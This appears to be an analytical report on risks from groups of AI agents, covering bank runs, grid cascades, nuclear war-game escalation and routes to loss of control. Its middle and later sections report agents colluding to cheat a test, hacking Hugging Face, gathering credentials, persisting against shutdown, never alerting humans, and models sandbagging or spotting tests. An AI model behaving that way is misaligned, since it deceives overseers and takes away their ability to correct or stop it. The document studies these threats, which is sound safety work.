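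Bank deposits may be a more immediate concern than trading. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and automatically move their users' money. Barr also said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

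Suppose a bank can raise cash equal to 5% of its deposits each day. If customers who hold 20% of the deposits withdraw them over five days, the bank can pay them all. If the customers' AI agents withdraw the same amount within an hour, it can't, even if its assets are worth more than its debts. Each agent would be protecting its user, and would have a reason to withdraw first if it expected others to withdraw, as in conflicts where each side attacks because it expects an attack.

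People with phones can already cause a fast bank run. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank and guaranteed its deposits. If AI agents were moving the money, regulators would have less time to decide on such a rescue, but deposit insurance and emergency loans would still work if they came quickly enough. An agent would also have less reason to move its user's money if it had information that the money was insured.

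In an analysis cited in the Bank's July report, the International Monetary Fund points out that AI systems are probabilistic, while payment systems need certain, predictable outcomes. If an agent sends money by mistake, it may be unclear who authorised the payment and who must cover the loss.

Financial authorities are still working out how to respond to these risks. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that in June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called on firms to create safeguards against AI-related risks. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, has raised the idea of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". The Bank is also helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios, so that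 central banks can observe how the agents behave together.

### A chain from household agents to a blackout

Power grids are tightly coupled because supply and demand must match at every moment. Nobody has publicly traced a blackout to general-purpose AI agents, but they might contribute to one.

A hypothetical region gets its power over four lines, each of which can carry 500 megawatts (MW). An agent that plans maintenance receives a forecast of 950 MW for Saturday night and schedules one line to be out for repair then. Grid operators generally require that the system can survive the loss of any one additional component. The plan meets this requirement because, if another line failed, the remaining two would carry 475 MW each.

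One night, the price of electricity drops. Thousands of household agents, all looking for cheap power, start charging cars at the same minute, and demand rises to 1,200 MW. The three lines that supply the region carry 400 MW each, which is within their limits. Then a falling branch knocks out one line. The other two now have to carry 600 MW each, which is over their limits, so protective equipment disconnects them. The region loses power even though every agent did what its principal wanted.

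Companies already control large numbers of thermostats, batteries and car chargers remotely, though mostly with ordinary software. The extra 250 MW is about what 36,000 cars draw at 7 kilowatts each, a plausible number of cars for a region of a million people. But the maintenance agent is conjecture, since human planners normally approve such repairs. It is also conjecture that general-purpose agents will control most of the chargers.

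There is good evidence that separately owned systems can react to a grid disturbance in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage disturbances in under two minutes. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, which suddenly removed 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Many apparently had equipment that disconnects after three disturbances within a minute. The grid stayed up, and the equipment wasn't intelligent, but the case shows that a shared rule is enough to make separate systems respond together. AI agents running on the same model could also respond together if they shared rules that nobody had written down.

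Failures are also known to spread from one power line to another. In August 2003, an alarm system in Ohio failed without its operators noticing, and several power lines sagged into trees. The failures cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The trouble built up over hours, but most of the final collapse took only a few minutes.

It is much less clear that a jump in demand would black out a real grid. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who switched on hacked air conditioners in Poland. A 1% rise in demand set off failures that cut off 86% of the load. A year later, Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick tested similar attacks on a model of a large North American grid that included its protective equipment. Most of the attacks caused limited power cuts rather than a complete blackout. Operators in the imagined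 region would probably notice demand rising above the forecast and could cut off some customers before the branch fell.

A complete blackout would not always be a catastrophe. Most customers had power again within two days of the 2003 outage, but researchers later attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to it, which is above the minimum scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A longer outage would be far worse, especially if it damaged large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. The Bank of England's July report also warns that disruption in energy or telecoms could quickly spread to the financial system.

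### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how language models behave in international crises. In each simulation, eight agents running on the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. They could choose from 27 actions, ranging from opening peace talks to launching a nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when the game began without conflict, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, whose stated reasoning for one strike included "We have it! Let's use it," launched them most often.

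Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer but no longer the most capable. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers. Twelve of the games had a deadline. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was a mistake.

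The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so 7% is a single case.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

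Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A model that always plans to stop short of the worst outcome is still dangerous if an accident can escalate its actions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

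The models' announcements were also least reliable when the stakes were highest. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. This is the problem of private information that makes bargains fail, and here a wrong guess about what a rival will do could lead to nuclear war. In more than 600 choices, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

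There are good reasons to doubt that models would behave this way in a real crisis. The game had a winner, so a model that was losing near the deadline had little to gain from restraint, and no city was at risk. Payne compares the rates of nuclear use with history, not with people playing the same game, and people may also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in office. However, Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts, and says the models were significantly more aggressive.

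Escalation also depends on how people set up the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple changes to an earlier war game and found much less escalation. A government that tests its own system carefully may be able to reduce escalation too, but it can't control how an opponent sets up its system.

The war games therefore tell us little about how likely a nuclear war is. They show that the same model can be restrained in one scenario and extremely aggressive in another, so a few calm test runs are not good grounds for reassurance. Governments are much more likely to use such models as advisers than to let them launch weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

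### The strike on a school in Minab

A human decision doesn't always prevent a terrible mistake. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

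The role of AI in the strike on the school is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

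The pace alone doesn't prove that people had no time to check the targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 21 people on duty around the clock for a day. A large military could easily provide that. But more time might not have helped if the reviewers saw only the same outdated information as the software.

The deaths exceed the minimum scale for a catastrophe, but the case is not evidence about groups of agents, because none of these accounts describes two agents affecting each other's actions. An old record that lists a school as a military building could mislead a single program, or an officer with a paper map. Minab is more relevant to how much protection human approval gives when people rely on a system they can't easily check.

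The essay for SIPRI describes how military agents could escalate a conflict. One country's agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into networks faster, while another country's agent learns that striking back protects its networks better than passive defence. Each then gives the other a reason to escalate, and the attacks begin to affect the real world. The scenario is plausible, but the essay doesn't cite a case of it happening.

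### Where people still decide

The three settings differ in how much agents already do and in how far people could undo a failure.

| Setting | What AI already does | What people still decide | What could turn a local failure into a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Research, coding and some limited transactions | Most important transactions, market rules and rescues | Payments fail for weeks, or many banks fail together |
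| Power grids | Little known use of general-purpose agents; ordinary software adjusts demand | Repairs and many emergency measures | The outage outlasts backup supplies or destroys equipment that is hard to replace |
| Military decisions | Helps to select targets | Final approval of strikes, according to Amodei | A nuclear-armed opponent mistakes an accident for an attack |

Finance is probably where large numbers of agents with different principals will interact first, because moving money requires only software and pays well. It also has the best means of recovery, including trading halts, cancelled trades and deposit insurance. Agents have much less freedom in military decisions, but a mistake there can kill people within minutes. Power grids fall between the two, since operators can usually restore power but can't quickly replace a destroyed transformer.

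A failure in one of these settings would most likely have to disable the means of recovery, there or in another setting, to become a catastrophe. A bank rescue needs working payment systems, and restarting a grid needs working communications. In a military crisis, nobody can pause both sides the way an exchange can halt trading. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, partly so that leaders could explain an accident before the other side responded. Two AI agents that traded attacks within seconds would leave leaders no time to use it.

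## Whether groups of agents could escape human control

AI systems that escaped human control might resist people's attempts to regain it, whereas nothing resists the people who try to restore a failed bank or power grid. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a loss of control. The AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them in an environment that gives them the opportunity.

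### How interaction changes the three conditions

Capabilities that could help agents escape human control include long-term planning, deception, persuasion, recognising tests and evading oversight. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough. A single agent would need the whole combination, but a group could divide it among its members. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents couldn't yet work alone for long enough to escape control, because they lost track of long tasks. By July, many of OpenAI's agents were running for several days and passing their work to other agents when their budgets ran out, so a group could continue a project for longer than any of its members.

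Interaction can push an agent's propensity either way, as when the agents attacking Hugging Face encouraged some harmful plans and vetoed another.

Bengio and colleagues describe an AI's environment in terms of the AI's access, its permissions and how critical the surrounding systems are. Contact with other agents can increase all three. Suppose one hospital agent can pay suppliers but can't edit their bank details, and another can edit the details but can't pay. If each agent acts on the other's requests, the pair can send money to any account, and someone who reviewed their permissions separately might not notice this.

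### The argument in five steps

The argument that a group could escape human control has five premises:

1. Groups of agents can do things that none of their members can do.
2. A group can come to pursue a goal that nobody assigned.
3. A group can persist after people try to stop it.
4. It can obtain enough resources to be dangerous.
5. People may then be unable to regain control.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the same form, with six premises, for the risk from AI systems that seek power. This form helps show where people disagree. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance, but someone who gives each 50% should give it about 3%. Estimating the premises independently would be a mistake, because a group capable enough to satisfy the first is also more likely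 to survive and find resources.

### Whether groups can do what their members cannot

Anthropic tested whether cooperation helps agents find security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same 15 open-source projects and a shared forum, and each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was valid and new. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

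Much of the difference came from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the same code. Based on rounded figures, the group found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found about 3.2, but with only 21 flaws in the smaller run, chance could explain much of that gap.

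The group was therefore not clearly more efficient. Its main advantage was being able to choose where to search, though its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Despite its larger search, the group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than cooperation.

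Speed may matter more than efficiency for loss of control. An agent generating 50 tokens a second would need about six days to produce 27 million tokens, while 45 such agents would need less than three and a half hours. Anderson points out that agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond. Real attacks often combine several weaknesses, and Anthropic's experiment didn't measure how well a group of agents does that.

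METR judged that one agent with the same amount of computation would not eventually have achieved several of the things the Hugging Face attackers did. This counts against the objection that a group's only advantage is more computation. Groups can also do worse than one agent. In one case, four agents that had different facts discussed a decision and made the wrong choice. Still, this premise has the best evidence of the five, at least for hacking.

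### Whether groups develop goals of their own

Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows one by Hu and Mallen about how swarms could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it has more reason than other agents to recruit a swarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals, and half of those 10 look for help, while only 1% of the other 990 do. About 15 agents then look for help, and about a third of them are ambitious, compared with 1% of all the agents.

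Anderson thinks goals could then drift within a swarm. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, those with ambitious goals have more reason to spread them. Attempts to remove swarms could have a similar effect, because the survivors will tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this account only partly. The agents looked for help because many of their tasks were impossible, rather than because they had ambitious goals. Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed, but expects that as agents improve, those with the most ambitious goals will get stuck most often. That seems doubtful, because developers will also give better agents harder tasks.

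The group also kept a modest goal. It took extreme steps, but nearly all of them were aimed at passing a test. Some agents did collect credentials for the group's general use. Goal drift might look like that in its early stages, but collecting credentials doesn't by itself show that the group had adopted a new goal.

An ambitious goal could spread more slowly than a modest one. If an agent with an ambitious goal tries to persuade others five times as often, but each attempt is a tenth as likely to work, the goal spreads half as fast. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, some Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the goal of whale conservation, but the goal of AI dominance didn't spread.

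Removal favours persistent swarms only if something also passes from one swarm to the next. The agent that started July's main message board seems to have worked out the method for itself, after OpenAI had erased the previous board. Similar agents with similar tasks can produce similar swarms even if nothing survives from the last one. Training is a more plausible way to pass on the habit of using message boards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that OpenAI's research model was still in training when its agents first used one. If the board helped them score higher, training would have reinforced its use.

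Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, worries that agents can develop misaligned goals more easily when they build their own communication channels. He is probably right, but these channels also help modest goals spread.

A modest goal gives an agent little reason to seize power. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that to have reason to seek power, an agent must care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful. An agent that cares only about a test ending on Friday gains nothing from controlling a company next year.

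The attack weakens some other reasons for doubt. Patel had doubted that an AI would start an elaborate conspiracy to pass a test, that agents with different tasks would join it, and that none of them would report it. All three happened in July. Some agents even risked failing their own tests to help the group, so their behaviour didn't serve only their own scores.

### Whether a group could survive attempts to stop it

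In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had shown an ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computers.

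Agents have since gone further. Patel, citing Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the attackers left eleven machines with software that would have restarted after a partial clean-up, and that the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. OpenAI's agents also regrouped twice after setbacks.

But the attackers also depended on OpenAI. Their models ran on its computers, and the attack died down once many of the agents had stopped. This kind of dependence makes a large group much easier to stop. If agents ran independently in 50 places and people had a 95% chance of shutting down each one, they would have only about an 8% chance of shutting down all 50. If every agent needs the same servers, shutting those down stops them all. The off-switch result proved it is possible for agents to resist a shutdown together even if each would accept it alone, but they would also need the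 means to resist.

Much therefore depends on whether agents could run copies of their model elsewhere. Patel doubted that the agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster had copied the weights, but wrote that the public evidence didn't rule it out. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over didn't have access to the weights. That is reassuring, but Patel notes that no independent investigation has covered this part of the attack.

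### Whether a group could obtain enough resources

A group of agents that left its developer's computers would need to find other computers to run on. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a METR analysis, a dangerous scale would be more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips or their equivalent. METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable rogue agents would reach that scale.

Renting 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. Even if each server had held eight H100s, which is unlikely, the total would have been 328 chips, about 3% of the dangerous scale. The largest AI data centres already have hundreds of thousands of chips, so a rogue group would also start with far less computing power than the companies trying to stop it.

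Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes a route that avoids the problem of finding chips. The agents stay hidden inside an AI company, which keeps supplying them with computers and building more capable models for them to recruit. They gain influence as the company hands more of its work to AI, and later as governments come to depend on the same systems. The agents would have to stay hidden for months or years. OpenAI's agents kept returning to message boards for two months, but the company is now looking for them.

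### Whether people could regain control

No real case has reached this stage, so the evidence is weakest here. The answer may depend as much on how far people rely on AI as on what the agents can do. Suppose a rogue group of agents runs on the same cloud service that thousands of hospitals use. A government could stop the group by switching off the service, but patients would die. People could then regain control only by causing extreme harm, which is enough to meet the definition of loss of control.

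People would have many advantages over such a group, including far more computers, their own AI systems and the legal power to seize equipment. Defenders could use the same agents that attackers use to find flaws, and then repair those flaws. A group that people could not easily defeat might also prefer to bargain rather than fight. But defensive agents help only if they stay on the defenders' side, and no agent in the July attack alerted a human.

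### How close the attack on Hugging Face came

Cotra wrote in August, in an essay that Patel quotes, that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage describes how far the agents had moved in their numbers, cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive, not the probability of a takeover. Cotra also expected agents to be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within about six months, or by the end of February 2027.

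Others find the attack much less extraordinary. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes security sceptics who see an ordinary failure involving poor isolation, exposed credentials, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation of the swarm "relatively mundane". Even Patel, who found the attack alarming, disagrees with Cotra's suggestion that it might be the last warning.

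Poor security explains how the agents got in, but not why hundreds of them joined the attack. The sceptics are more persuasive when they argue that, if better isolation would have prevented it, developers can fairly easily reverse some of the apparent progress towards a takeover.

Cotra's figure is also hard to assess because it has no fixed scale. An attack by 700 agents may well be more than halfway to the cooperation a takeover would require, but the agents' resources were nowhere near the level METR considers dangerous. A takeover would require success at every step, so great progress on cooperation can't make up for a lack of computers.

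### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if no agent disobeys them, escapes or joins a secret group. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they can no longer steer the results.

Andrew Critch described one version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In this scenario, companies hand their management to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch argues that such a process can continue no matter which agents fill its roles, just as a group of friends walking to a restaurant still arrives if the leaders change on the way. It can be easier to change the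 whole group's mind than to persuade one person not to go.

Suppose automated firms make up 10% of an economy and grow by 10% a year, while firms run by people grow by 2%. After 30 years, the automated firms would make up just over half of the economy, even though the other firms kept growing. Closing one automated firm would change little, because another would take its customers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extended this argument to governments and culture. Institutions serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them do so. The effects could reinforce one another, for example if automated firms used their wealth to weaken the laws that restrain them.

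Some critics of Critch consider this ordinary misalignment. They argue that if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners wouldn't let it destroy things they need to live. But owners who all want to slow down may still be unable to, because the first to do so would lose business to the rest. Competing fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks for the same reason.

People can keep their influence after institutions stop needing their work. Pensioners in many countries, for example, vote, own shares and receive public support. Mass unemployment alone would therefore not be enough for people to gradually lose control. They would also have to lose their rights as voters and owners, or stop using them effectively, which could happen if they relied on AI for advice about how to vote and invest.

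A commenter on *Even if we solve alignment, Moloch can still kill us*, an essay about destructive competition, argues that coordination is "just not that hard" and that slightly more advanced agents could make binding commitments to avoid ruinous conflict. The experimental evidence is mixed. Mythos 5 agents accepted the result of a contest that nobody enforced, while agents in the vending game broke price agreements for a small advantage. Even agents that kept every promise to one another might protect only themselves and their owners, as a cartel protects its members at its customers' expense.

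## What international reports and expert surveys conclude

Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether competition would lead companies to hand the economy over to AI, or whether a group of agents could seize control. So governments have asked large panels of experts to review the evidence, and researchers have surveyed experts directly. The panels take the risks from groups of agents seriously but have published little about them, and much of what they have published predates the attack on Hugging Face.

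### The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report reviews published research. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but they don't endorse any particular policy.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and published in January 2025, had no section on groups of agents. Its closest finding concerned single points of failure. If banks and hospitals all rely on a few general-purpose AI systems, a bug in one system could disrupt many of these institutions at once. This would be a correlated failure, as when agents at fifty hospitals misread the same drug label.

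For the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable AI. They wanted to complement broader work such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly had created in August 2025. They dropped the separate section on single points of failure and added a paragraph about groups of agents to the section on reliability. In that paragraph, they warn that errors can spread from agent to agent, and that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together.

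Bengio and colleagues also write that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". The only example involving several agents in their table of documented failures is a failure to manage shared resources, much like the one in the GovSim fishing experiment. They add that researchers studied groups of simpler software agents for years, but that it is unclear how much of that work applies to language models.

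### What has changed since February 2026

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of its statements about single agents are now out of date. It said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task they could manage had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) has since reported that public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is a lower standard than "reliably". Still, the reported growth is much faster, since doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10.

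The July attack made two more of the report's judgments out of date. The report had said that agents couldn't work alone for long periods, and that they had persisted against attempts to stop them only in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues were also somewhat reassured that models that tried to undermine oversight usually failed in basic ways or were detected. An OpenAI team did detect the agents' message board in May, but the agents still broke into another company in July.

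The report's broader conclusion, that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, may still be right. But several of the reasons for it no longer hold, so it now depends mostly on the agents' lack of resources and their reliance on their developer's computers.

The report's claim that evidence is limited has held up better. Researchers have since measured how errors and cheating spread, but they usually introduced the first case themselves. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test rather than in a product that customers use, and the agents mostly passed on plans and methods rather than mistakes. There is still little evidence about how often factual errors cascade through the groups of agents that companies deploy.

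### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

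One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, which covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and most of the other risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in this one. To rate harm over the next five years, each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody takes further precautions, and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective ones.

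Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Those five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Multi-agent risks also missed the top five when all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and the fifth-ranked risk was chosen by 21.6%.

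Even assuming practical precautions, experts put the chance of multi-agent risks causing a catastrophe within five years at between 5% and 10%. Only five of the 24 risks were above 10%, led by dangerous capabilities and by weapons and cyberattacks, at 12% each.

"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The death threshold is 20,000 times California's threshold of 50, but the financial one is only 100 times the state's $1 billion. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) was misleading when it described a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", because an expert who expected a purely financial disaster would have given the same answer. Axios also presented the findings alongside news of the attack on Hugging Face,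 which happened eight months after the experts had finished.

The survey's percentages are probably too high. Without further precautions, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), though Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks probably overlap and they didn't ask about the combined chance. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

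MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk management frameworks. Even if the experts overestimated multi-agent risks tenfold, the chance would still be 0.5% to 1%, which is high for harm on this scale.

### How far the experts agreed

Each expert gave a spread of probabilities for severity instead of a single rating, so the study has no simple measure of how much they agreed about it. They differed most over how likely a catastrophe was. They agreed more about who should act, and for most risks they put the main responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

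Experts were divided over how responsible infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, should be for multi-agent risks. One expert rated them highly responsible because agents reach their tools through these companies' networks. Saeri and colleagues consider this a dispute about how far back along a chain of causes responsibility should go, which is a question of values, so more evidence may not resolve it.

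Another expert objected to treating multi-agent systems as a separate category of risk, calling them "more a catalyst of other risks". On this view, a cyberattack by a thousand agents still counts as a cyberattack, and the way to prevent it is to control what deployed AI systems can do. The study didn't count how many others agreed, but some clearly didn't. One worried less about a single very powerful AI than about many systems coordinating. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find a fault.

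The catalyst view is a good reason not to read too much into the ranking. The attack on Hugging Face would fit under multi-agent risks, misalignment or dangerous capabilities, but the study lists each risk under only one heading. If dangerous capabilities had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a quarter of those catastrophes required many agents working together, interaction between agents would be essential to 3 percentage points of the risk that the study counts under dangerous capabilities.

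The catalyst view is incomplete, though, for the same reason as the objection that groups only amplify known risks. Controls aimed at misuse, misalignment or dangerous capabilities would not have stopped the twelve hospital agents from emptying the blood reserve.

*Expert Survey*, an earlier study from May 2025, scored research topics by multiplying their importance by how feasible progress seemed, so research on a risk could score well even if the risk was not among the top dangers. Work on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly, although forecasting AI capabilities came first.

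### What researchers still don't know how to do

More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including the stability of groups. It describes some of them as fairly well established, but practices for multi-agent systems as still "an area of ongoing research".

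Their priorities include ways to test groups of agents by attacking them, to monitor large numbers of agents after deployment, and to identify agents so that people can trace their actions. They also want ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Developers increasingly rely on such supervision, including in their own safety tests, and people may struggle to verify the results. A supervising agent and the agent it supervises also form a multi-agent system, and could collude.

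The document is good evidence of what researchers want to work on, but it doesn't estimate how likely any failure is. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also caution that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, developers' failure to use available methods mattered more than a lack of research.

The Australian report on multi-agent systems, from August 2026, explains why some gaps are hard for any one company to close. Reid and colleagues reviewed the literature and consulted ten people in industry, but ran no experiments. They found that researchers lack good methods for evaluating groups of agents, that agents lack common standards for proving their identity, and that evidence on some kinds of failure is thin. Some oversight methods also depend on features of today's models that may not last. For example, reading a model's written reasoning is useful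 only while that reasoning remains readable and honest.

A company that runs all the agents in a group can test them together. If three companies' agents share a marketplace, none of the three can test the whole group without the others' help. On the open internet, a company may not know which agents its own will meet. Reid and colleagues conclude that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some of these gaps, but they do not recommend policies.

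Some of the most basic scientific questions are also open. Those raised in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) include when interaction amplifies errors and when it dampens them, whether any general theory could predict when a group will be more reliable than its members, and how to trace a group's failure to particular agents. The blood reserve is a difficult case for any such tracing method because every agent kept to its limit, so examining them one by one would reveal no culprit.

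The agreement among these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. At least five people, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the Delphi study and the Singapore Consensus. The Singapore Consensus also draws directly on the International AI Safety Report.

### Why tests of single agents say little about groups

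Most safety tests put one agent in an artificial environment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reviewed 40 such tests and found that they focus on outside threats, such as malicious users, more than on problems that arise within the agent. When the researchers ran twelve models through four of the tests, the rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a measure where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

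This means that a model's high score on one test is weak evidence that it will score well on another. The tests may still be sound, since a model could be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting hidden instructions. But if results from single-agent tests don't predict one another, there is little reason to expect them to predict how a group of agents will behave.

Testing every pair of agents would help, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 and 100 form 4,950. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board formed about 719,000 pairs. A developer could reduce the work by testing kinds of agent instead of individuals. If 100 agents run on three models, there are six combinations to test, including each model paired with itself. But agents on the same model can behave differently when they have different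 instructions, tools and memories.

Even testing every pair of agents can miss a failure that appears only in larger groups. The twelve hospital agents form 66 pairs, and each pair would pass because it would take only 200 of the 1,000 units of blood. Any group of up to ten would also pass. An evaluator would have to test at least eleven agents at once to see the problem, and would have no obvious reason to choose that number.

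### Agents that know they are in a test

A test is also less informative if the agent recognises it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably in a test. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its results could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. The International AI Safety Report describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

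This problem could be worse in groups, because only one agent needs to recognise the test if it can tell the others. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one agent in a group of 100 notices is 99.4%.

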